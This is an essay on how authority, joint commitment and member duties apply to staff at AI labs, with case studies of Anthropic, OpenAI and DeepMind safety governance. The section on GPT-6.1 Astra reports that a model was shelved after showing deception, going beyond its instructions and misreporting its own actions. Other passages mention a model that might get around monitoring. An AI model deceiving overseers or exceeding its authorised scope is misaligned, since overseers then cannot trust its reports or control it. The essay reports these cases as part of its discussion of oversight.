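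The first is the normal justification thesis, under which you should treat someone's instructions as authoritative if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following them than by relying on your own judgement. The researcher already has reasons to avoid helping terrorists and to avoid withholding a useful product needlessly. If the lab's review process weighs these reasons better than the researcher does, the thesis supports following the lab.

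The second condition is that getting the answer right matters more than deciding for yourself. An expert might choose your friends better than you do, but choosing them yourself is part of what makes them your friends. Getting a release decision right matters more than making it yourself, because most of the danger falls on other people.

Third, the authority has to base its instructions on the reasons that apply to the people who receive them. A manager who holds back a model to embarrass another department fails this condition, even if the model happens to be dangerous.

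When an authority meets these conditions, its instructions are pre-emptive reasons. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's claim that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". The researcher therefore shouldn't weigh the lab's decision against their own reading of the tests. The lab has already considered the tests, and a researcher who reweighs them loses the benefit of having someone better do it. The researcher may still believe that the model is safe and say so in meetings, but shouldn't act on that belief.

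A researcher who defers to the lab except when they feel very sure will do better than one who always defers only if they are right in most of those exceptions. If the researcher and the lab disagree about 100 models, and the lab is right about 70 of them, a researcher who always defers acts correctly 70 times. A researcher who makes exceptions for the 20 cases where they feel surest, and is right in 8 of them, acts correctly only 66 times. If they are right in 12, they act correctly 74 times. Raz's case for setting one's own view aside is therefore strong only where people can't reliably tell which of their disagreements with the lab they are right about.

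Raz accepts a principle much like Wolff's. He says reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what one should do, all things considered. But the things to consider include whose judgement is better. Someone who decides to follow a competent authority has used their own judgement, just as they do when they decide to keep a promise. On this view, the researcher can hold back the model because the lab says so and still be autonomous.

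This reply works only if the researcher believes the lab meets Raz's conditions. Kirby finds that Raz's writings are inconsistent about whether authority requires this belief. If it doesn't, a lab with excellent reviewers has authority even over a researcher who thinks they are incompetent, and that researcher would not be following their own judgement by complying. If it does, a researcher who loses faith in the reviewers may no longer be subject to the lab's authority.

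Raz's later work requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises that requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and AI labs illustrate how demanding it is. To know whether a lab's decisions to withhold models are better than their own, researchers would need to know how many of those models were dangerous, but an unreleased model provides little evidence of what it would have done after release.

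Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A researcher might make better decisions by following orders from a brilliant evaluator at a rival company. That is a good reason to take the evaluator's advice, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to issue orders or to complain when the researcher ignores them.

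The researcher's own lab differs from the rival's evaluator in that the researcher joined it. This makes little difference for Raz, who thinks that consent can at most tip the balance when an authority almost meets the other conditions. On his view, an incompetent lab would gain hardly any authority from an employment contract, and a competent lab would have nearly as much authority without a contract as with one. Many people would say instead that joining is what matters, because it makes the lab's commitment partly the researcher's own. Whether it does depends on how separate people come to hold one commitment.

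### The new hire

Suppose someone started at the lab last month. Their contract says they will follow company policies. They had no part in writing the safety framework, have only now read it, and think it is too strict.

Michael Bratman would ask what the new hire intends. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention out of the plans of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if:

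- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is largely out in the open.

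They can have different reasons for going and need not owe each other anything. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play beautifully together. A member who intends to play the piece and knowingly wrecks it is irrational, other things being equal, but wrongs the others only if something else, such as a promise, creates a duty.

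The new hire doesn't intend that the lab hold back its models, so on this account they don't share the intention and aren't irrational to ignore it. Their contract may still oblige them to follow the framework, but only because the contract is a promise. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, also limits the theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It might describe the handful of people who drafted the framework, but it wasn't meant for a company with thousands of staff and a chief executive.

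Obligation is central to Margaret Gilbert's account of acting together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she describes José and Marta walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta, unlike a passer-by, is in a position to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he won't. If he wants to go home, he needs her agreement. Gilbert explains this by their joint commitment to pursue a goal "as a body", which holds even if both secretly hope never to reach the bank.

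In the basic case, people become jointly committed by openly expressing their readiness. They can also express readiness to be committed by a procedure, such as the decisions of one member. The new hire's contract looks like an example of the latter, and it could make them a party to a framework they hadn't read. But *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of one of Gilbert's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that the parties must be aware that the commitment will make them owe one another certain conduct. A signature under forty pages of standard terms is weak evidence of that awareness. The lab will have much better evidence if its managers explain the framework to new staff, tell them that colleagues may hold each other to it, and ask whether they accept this.

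If the new hire is a party to the commitment, they can't drop the framework just because they have changed their mind. They can probably resign, because most people understand that they may leave a job. Gilbert describes two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue, each understanding that they will walk together only as long as it suits them both, so either can stop without asking. But an understanding that people may leave the lab doesn't imply that they may stay and ignore its policies.

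On Gilbert's account, the new hire has obligations to colleagues, but a member of the public who relied on the framework has no standing under the joint commitment to complain. These obligations aren't moral obligations as such. Gang members can be jointly committed to a robbery, and each has the standing to demand that the others turn up, though none of them should make that demand or give in to it. So a joint commitment might bind the new hire to the framework without settling whether they ought to follow it. Tam, in *The Legitimacy of Groups*, argues that members of such groups must defer to "our" norms as a matter of course, which raises the question of when a group's authority over them is legitimate. Raz's conditions could supply an answer.

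Raimo Tuomela would have the new hire reason as a member of the group from the start. *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (Hakli, Miller and Tuomela, 2010) describes how group members sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", which Tuomela calls thinking in the "we-mode". A group in the we-mode has an ethos, its central goals and values, which its members treat as their reason for acting.

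In *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, Tuomela considers what happens when newcomers don't share the founders' goals. A few friends agree to go to the opera once a month. As they admit more people, the members start to disagree about which opera to see, so they vote and all go along with the result. When people act as members, the group's ethos should still take priority over their private views. According to *Responsibility of Groups*, members may not act against the ethos, and only a collective decision can change it.

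On Tuomela's account, the new hire should follow the framework at work if it belongs to the lab's ethos, and try to change it through the lab's procedures. But a lab's ethos probably includes making AI useful as well as making it safe. A researcher could sincerely ask "What should we do?" and conclude that withholding a safe model betrays what the lab stands for. People who reason in the we-mode don't put their private interests first, but they can still disagree about what the group's values require.

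Tuomela compares members to actors, who take on the attitudes of a role. This explains how someone can work for a goal they don't personally hold, but unlike actors, researchers are blamed for what they do in their role. *Group Morality and Moral Groups* reports a worry that groups of this kind threaten their members' rights and autonomy, partly because members may not leave without permission. The 2021 talk rejects the worry and points out that Tuomela, like Gilbert, separates a group's norms from morality, so criminals can be loyal to their gang's code without behaving morally.

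### A promise kept by people who don't believe in it

All three accounts require a lot of employees. In *Massively Shared Agency* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that large organisations can function with much less. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Neither painter cares whether the house gets painted. When Charlie threatens to quit halfway through, Baker doesn't mind, because he will be paid anyway. Yet Shapiro argues that if Charlie stays, they will have intentionally painted the house together.

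According to Shapiro, the members of a group share a plan. Somebody designed it so that the group could do the job by following it, and most members accept it. Accepting the plan commits a member to doing their own part and letting others do theirs, even without knowing what those parts are. Shapiro thinks organisations should make their plans and chains of command so extensive that "alienated" members, who don't care about the goal, act just like committed ones.

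A company's authority doesn't depend on each employee's acceptance. If most of its members accept the rules that make someone the boss, that person is a new hire's boss even if the new hire doesn't intend to listen. But Shapiro means only that, according to the organisation's plans, the new hire is obliged to obey, and bank robbers can have a boss in the same sense. If employees aren't committed to the plans, it may not even be irrational for them to ignore the boss.

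A lab can keep its promise through people who think the promise is silly, as Pettit's account of group agents also allows. Their disagreement does not by itself stop the promise from belonging to the lab. If it did, every large company would lose its commitments whenever morale fell.

Indifference becomes a problem, though, when a plan leaves something out. Baker scrapes because Abel's plan requires it, but when Charlie threatens to leave, Baker doesn't look for another painter. An evaluator with the same attitude will run every test on the list without mentioning that it omits the model's most worrying ability. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and no checklist can specify in advance everything this will require. A lab with a completely alienated staff can keep a promise to run ten named tests, but to keep a promise that safeguards will be sufficient, it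 needs at least some people who care whether they are and have enough influence to act.

There is also a limit to how much members can disagree and still share a plan, because Shapiro requires most of them to accept it. People who would work around the framework whenever they could get away with it do not accept it. If most of a lab's staff were like that, the framework would be a written document but not the lab's shared plan.

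### One wants more caution, the other less

Ines and Jonas work at the same lab, and both are well informed and sincere. Ines thinks the lab's safety framework lets dangerous models through, while Jonas thinks it holds back safe ones and that patients will die waiting for drugs those models could help discover. If Ines may follow her conscience against the lab's decision, may Jonas follow his?

A principle of autonomy doesn't justify treating Ines and Jonas differently, so any justification has to come from some other difference between them. Under Wolff's version, both should decide for themselves. Under Raz's, both should act on their own judgement, all things considered. Neither version refers to caution. Gilbert allows that morality may permit or even require people to stop taking part without the others' agreement, but that could apply to either Ines or Jonas.

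Raz's theory can justify deferring to a lab when it holds a model back but not when it clears one, because the lab may be more reliable in one direction than in the other. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and that a lab keen to sell its models clears 95% of the safe ones and 30% of the dangerous ones. Two researchers, Ines and Jonas, each judge any model correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent of the lab's. When the lab holds back a model that Jonas thinks is safe, the model is dangerous about 71% of the time, so he should defer. When the lab clears a model that Ines thinks is dangerous, she is right about 64% of the time, so she shouldn't defer.

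This is a good reason to listen to Ines at a company under commercial pressure, but it depends entirely on the direction of the lab's bias. If fear of scandal makes the lab clear only 70% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones, the figures swap, and Jonas should trust his own judgement instead. A dangerous release is usually worse than a delay, which favours caution, but Jonas will dispute how much worse it is. Each of them will also tend to believe that the lab's bias is the opposite of their own.

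Another answer is that refusing to act differs from acting against the rule. Ines and Jonas could each do either, though people often picture Ines as wanting to take no part in a release and Jonas as wanting to override everyone else.

| | Refuses to take part | Acts against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ines (more caution) | Won't help to release a model | Damages the model's files so that nobody can release it |
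| Jonas (less caution) | Won't monitor a released model for misuse | Publishes a model that the lab is holding back |

There is a good reason to treat acting alone more strictly than refusing. If any of 100 engineers could publish a dangerous model alone, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would think so. A group of careful people can therefore be reckless if each member can act alone. Refusal usually has less effect because the lab can give the work to someone else, but this isn't true when nobody else can do it. If a launch needed all 100 engineers, and each had the same independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, the lab would fail to launch safe models 63% of the time.

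So under this distinction, Ines and Jonas are equally free to refuse, and neither may act unilaterally. In practice it still tends to favour caution, because releasing a model takes many people's work and withholding one takes less. But the distinction isn't enough to determine which refusals are justified. It doesn't explain what is wrong with Jonas's refusal to monitor a released model, which could leave the public exposed while the lab looks for someone else to do it.

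Duties to outsiders can explain why researchers may be more cautious than their lab's safety commitments require, but not less. Conscience may give Jonas a say over his own work, but not over how much danger strangers face. The lab told those strangers that it would not release certain models without safeguards, and some of them may have relied on this. Such commitments also restrict early release, not delay. OpenAI said that it wouldn't deploy very capable models until it had built safeguards, but it didn't promise to deploy them as soon as it had. Outsiders could therefore complain of a broken safety promise if Jonas published a model early, but not if Ines persuaded the lab to wait longer than its framework demands.

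Jonas can rightly answer that the patients are outsiders too, and a lab that ignored them would be judging badly. But unless the lab has promised them a release date, waiting doesn't break a promise to them. Jonas's argument succeeds only if the benefit to them is great enough to justify breaking a promise to everyone else, and if he is entitled to make that decision alone.

Duties to outsiders aren't enough on their own either, since they might seem to let Ines damage the model's files, and the public might even thank her for it. The limit on acting alone is needed to rule that out, because she could be one of the few who are wrong. Together, the two limits allow her to refuse to help with a release, provided that others can still do the work, and forbid the other three acts in the table. This holds whether Ines or Jonas has thought harder about the question. Jonas could accept both limits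 after weighing the reasons for himself, and would then be autonomous in Raz's sense while he waits. The limits forbid him to publish the model even if he rejects them.

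## Who inside a lab has to carry out its commitments?

Suppose a lab has promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards work. An evaluator runs tests and a recruiter fills vacancies, and neither job description mentions the promise. If both do exactly what their contracts require, the lab may still break the promise, perhaps because nobody noticed that it never hired the security engineers needed for the safeguards.

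### What the lab's duty asks of its members

A member duty is a duty that falls on a person because the organisation they belong to has a duty. Collins's *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* divides member duties into two stages. First, each member should use their role to get the organisation to assign jobs that, if enough people did them, would fulfil its duty in most likely futures. Once those jobs exist, each member should use their role to help fulfil the organisation's duty. Members have to do this only "as appropriate". The recruiter may only need to check that there is nothing to do, while the chief executive could spend most of the week on it.

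Member duties can go beyond a job description. Collins thinks that if a university ought to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, a lecturer there has some duty to push for the sale, even though no contract mentions it. But this duty covers only what the lecturer does through their role. Suppose the university will sell only if a rival does, and the lecturer could persuade the rival by promising to teach badly and ruin their own university's student ratings. Even if the lecturer ought to do this, it wouldn't be a member duty, because teaching badly on purpose isn't acting through their role. Similarly, Ines's membership of her lab may require her to argue all week against a release, but it can't require her to damage the model's files.

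Other duties can outweigh a member duty. The philosopher David Copp argues that an organisation can therefore have a duty, all things considered, even when its members' duties to do their parts are only provisional. Suppose a lab has promised to warn hospitals within a day if it finds that its model can break into their systems. It finds that the model can, but the only engineer who can explain how has a child in intensive care. The lab ought to send the warning even though the engineer ought to stay with the child.

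Collins accepts that Copp may be right about such cases, but would still ask why only one engineer could explain the flaw, since somebody should probably have trained a second. Collins argues that whenever an organisation fails in a duty, at least one member has at some point failed in a duty they had as a member. Someone may have been careless or malicious, or the people who set up the organisation may have left out back-ups and checks.

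A member can also fail because of a reasonable mistake. Collins imagines Sam, a Starbucks executive who reasonably believes that a capable colleague will make sure coffee growers get decent pay. In fact, the colleague isn't planning to do anything. Sam isn't to blame, but has still failed to do what a member ought to do. Collins compares this to someone who doesn't rescue a drowning toddler because they reasonably but wrongly believe they would drown too.

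This conflicts with Pettit's reading of the launch review, in which the lab alone is at fault. Suppose the lab's security was inadequate, as C thought, and A and B were wrong to pass it. Collins would ask why. If they skimmed the test results, they failed in their member duties. If the evidence would have misled any careful reviewer, Collins concludes that the lab could not have judged correctly either, so it had no duty to.

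That last step seems too quick. If an honest mistake leaves Sam's duty in place and only removes the blame, it is odd for honest mistakes by A and B to cancel the lab's duty. It would be simpler to say that the lab, A and B all failed in their duties but are not to blame. Collins's main claim would still hold, but it would be less useful for working out who is to blame, because the member who failed might be blameless.

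The claim is more useful for deciding what to do next. Collins thinks an organisation's failure often gives its members new duties, such as finding out whose beliefs were wrong, admitting the mistake and changing the procedure. A, B and C would have these duties after a bad launch even if none of them deserved blame.

Collins thinks a lab's duty is more than the sum of its members' duties. A well-run team of lifeguards assigns a back-up, so if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. The team therefore controls whether somebody drags the boat, though neither lifeguard does. A lab that promises adequate safeguards likewise has to make sure the work gets done when the person who usually does it is ill, mistaken or on holiday.

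### Many hands and bystanders

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually by what they did and knew, and gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected the usual answer of blaming whoever is at the top, because it overlooks subordinates who knew more. Blaming the whole organisation is also common, but he rejected that too because members' contributions differ so much.

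Thompson was mainly concerned with blame after a failure. Having many hands can also cause the failure, if each person leaves the work to the others. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Every other voice a student heard was a recording, including one that mentioned having seizures and later seemed to have one. Each student therefore faced the emergency alone but believed that a certain number of other people could hear it.

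| Bystanders, including the participant | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others diffused responsibility. The participants who did nothing were often visibly upset, so indifference doesn't explain their behaviour well.

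If real bystanders had behaved like the participants, and independently of one another, the chance that at least one would seek help before the victim's seizure ended would have been 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Similarly, a lab might gain very little by sending a warning to five people instead of one.

Later research found a weaker effect. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of bystanders reduced helping overall, but less in dangerous emergencies. In a 2020 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Someone intervened in about nine in ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

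A worrying test result at a lab is probably more like the intercom experiment than a street fight. The danger is ambiguous, and people read about it separately, without seeing whether anyone else has reacted. Unlike Darley and Latané's participants, they can ask one another. In a 2019 study of workplaces, Insiya Hussain and colleagues found that employees were less likely to raise a problem with their managers if they thought their colleagues knew about it too. This is Sam's mistake, and the finding suggests that widely known problems may be the ones managers don't hear about.

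The evidence for naming one responsible person as a remedy is mixed. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability made people think more carefully only when they knew in advance that they would have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it. A safety officer who answers only to a chief executive known to want a launch may therefore be worse than no officer, because the lab can cite the officer's approval to defend the launch.

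Since 2016, British banks have had to name senior managers responsible for particular areas. In a 2020 evaluation by one of their regulators, most of the firms surveyed said this had improved behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

The alarm system OpenAI described in August 2026 shows how a lab can reduce the problem without naming one person as responsible. The system monitors OpenAI's most capable models during training and testing. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

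Alerting three teams at once could reproduce the result of the intercom experiment, since each team may assume that another is handling the alert. The deadline and the default should help, because a team that isn't sure what it is looking at still knows what to do. Giving one person on each shift the job of stopping the run would help more.

### Who decides at three labs

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and deployment can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

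The board and the trust normally hear about a decision only after the two executives have made it. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. The exception is sensible because a company can nearly always find a rival that seems more dangerous.

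The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its resources, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of breaches. Someone who thinks the officer has misread the policy might therefore have to complain to the officer. Anthropic deals with this by letting staff report anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one of the other recipients must be an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and a board member must be available for complaints about the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any substantiated breach that creates a material safety risk. The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree about a launch.

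OpenAI gives its advisers less formal power. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

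For legal purposes, OpenAI's "we" refers to more than one company. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. A regulator can tell from this which company to pursue, but not which employee has to act.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate" governance bodies must approve a plan for handling a model that nears a dangerous threshold. The framework's examples of these bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A model that has reached such a threshold can go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts the argument that it is safe. This effectively gives that body a veto, but the framework doesn't specify which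 council has it.

| | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, when the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Board and trust; at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | The board, which can reverse the decision | The board's safety committee, which can review the decision; employees can request a summary |
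| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | One or more councils | No one else named | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |

Anthropic's arrangement makes it easiest to identify who should have acted. OpenAI's arrangement gives the board clearer power to intervene in an ordinary launch, though the committee needs to know about a problem in time. All three labs leave the first decision to people inside the company, who generally have a stake in its success.

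Under these arrangements, most employees may be told things or may complain, but they have no other role. On Collins's account, they also have member duties, which they can't fulfil without knowing what the lab has promised. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures were kept in silos. "I could never really tell what we had promised", the employee wrote, or whether anyone had done it or was working on it.

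This is one anonymous person's account and may not be typical. But if it was accurate, that employee could not have noticed a broken promise, however conscientious they were. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, which helps mainly those who already suspect something. Anthropic shares lightly redacted Risk Reports with nearly all its staff without being asked. Labs have legitimate reasons to restrict some of this information, and sharing it carries risks. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). But a list of a lab's public promises, with a name beside each, would reveal hardly any secrets.

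### The board that could not enforce its decision

OpenAI's board had more formal power in November 2023 than any safety committee has now. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

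Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted to remove Altman. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return under a mostly new board.

People still disagree about how much the dispute was about safety, so the crisis is not a clear case of a board trying to enforce a safety commitment. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about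 product safety or the pace of development.

The OpenAI case does show how much a board depends on the staff. On Shapiro's account, a boss has authority within an organisation only while most members accept the rules that put the boss in charge. Nearly everyone at OpenAI rejected the board's decision, and the board had no other way to enforce it. The board's power to reverse a launch under the Preparedness Framework has the same weakness. Executives have to order the model withdrawn and engineers have to withdraw it. If nearly all of them would rather resign, the board can insist only by risking the company.

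Employees could in principle use the same power to defend a safety commitment, by threatening to leave if the leadership broke it, but this would probably be harder to organise. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had one simple demand and an offer of work for everybody, and many of them stood to lose money from a planned share sale if the company collapsed. Only a few dozen people might know about a possible breach of a technical threshold, and they might disagree about whether it was one.

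### Who slowed Astra and who scrapped its successor?

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 were closer to what a safety framework is meant to produce. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security and monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

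At this threshold, as at the one in biology, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under the new controls, but kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but later linked that pause to the Hugging Face hack, which did not involve Astra.

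Whether OpenAI kept its promise therefore depends on whether, and when, its new controls amounted to a Critical standard, and somebody had to judge that. OpenAI used "we" throughout its announcements, as it did in the original promise, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that the company had not said who made the August decision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters about the changes on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but that does not show that he made the decision.

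If OpenAI followed its procedure, the Safety Advisory Group assessed Astra, and Altman or a designee made the decision. Even the group's involvement is uncertain, because the leadership may decide without it.

Another undertaking had no obvious owner. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still doing so when Astra apparently reached that level. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but somebody should have noticed that a model was approaching the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation oversee the framework's design, so this was probably their job.

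In September OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and confirmed the decision on 28 September after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

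Jain is the only person publicly associated with this decision, and may have made it, recommended it or only announced it. Under the framework, Altman or a designee again had the final say, and the designee could have been Jain.

It is also unclear who set the standard. The framework mentions low levels of deception as one possible argument that a model is safe enough, but gives no figure. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra without clearly breaking a published promise, so the decision depended on people who cared about the safeguards' purpose and had enough influence to act on it.

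The decision was also expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that users had responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company made the decision itself, since it may decide differently next time and competitors may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. People with a financial interest in the outcome would then no longer make the final decision, although a lab would still need employees who report bad test results honestly.

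It matters who made these decisions, even if they were good ones, because outsiders need to know whether OpenAI would do the same again under a different head of safety. If it slowed Astra because one executive insisted, the restraint could disappear when that executive leaves. Keeping the names private may protect a cautious executive from angry investors, but OpenAI could answer much of this question without naming anyone, by publishing what the advisory group recommended and whether the leadership followed it.

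### One safety team or several?

Two weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed such risks, at the end of July. According to the report, OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

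Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they seem to disagree less about the arrangement than about what to call it. TNW reported that the team's previous head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI after about five months in the post. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety and security, and model development.

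The change was also less sudden than it looked. In April 2025 a spokesperson had told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group governed it. Aleksander Mądry had lost the post of head of Preparedness in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left it by April 2025. With turnover like this, a lab needs a record of its promises that doesn't depend on the team head's memory.

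Labs have good reason to spread safety staff among the people who build models. Safety staff who work there see problems earlier, understand the systems better and can correct faults while they are still easy to fix. A central team may write warnings that nobody reads, and engineers may come to think of safety as that team's job. In Collins's terms, the engineers would wrongly believe that their own efforts were superfluous.

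But a central team can see how risks combine. In one example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring that all the other safeguards depend on. Separate cybersecurity and autonomy teams could each find a tolerable level of risk and miss the combined danger. Staff inside a product team may also find it harder to object when their manager has a launch date to meet.

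To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator inside a product team notices 90% of serious problems but presses only 60% of those hard enough that the lab acts. The lab then deals with 54% of its serious problems. A central evaluator notices only 65% but presses 95% of them, so the lab deals with about 62%. If the first evaluator stays with the product team but answers to a head of safety outside it, and therefore presses 85% of the problems they notice, the lab deals with about 77%.

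So where safety staff sit probably matters less than who can promote or dismiss them. OpenAI's arrangement, as its spokesperson describes it, could resemble the last of these cases. But its benefits also depend on whom the head of safety answers to. TNW reported that OpenAI folded safety into its research organisation in July, when the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A head of safety who answers to the person responsible for finishing the next model is more senior than the evaluator but under much the same pressure.

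Someone outside the product teams should also be responsible for judging the combined risk, with a deputy who can do it when they are away. Whoever reorganises a safety team has a member duty to check, before the change takes effect, that each of the lab's promises still has somebody to carry it out.

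## What happens to a commitment when the organisation changes it?

A lab can end a safety commitment by rewriting the document that contains it, even if it keeps every safety job filled. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026, and people still disagree about whether doing so broke a promise.

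### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level had its own security and deployment measures. If tests suggested that a model in training was close to the next level and the measures for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

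Anthropic expected to revise the policy and promised to publish changes before they took effect. It thought most of them would be "incremental". The only situation it described that might justify a substantial loosening was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

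Anthropic soon widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain that from the second version of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, while on the opening page of the March 2025 version Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

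| | September 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards lag behind its models | When it clearly leads with a highly capable model and can't show that the risk is contained, or when all such rivals can show this and it can't match them | The same, but it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own task, with each level defined before the company reaches it | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry | The same |
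| Reporting | Test results, where possible | Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | The same, and the trust can demand an outside review |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same | The same |

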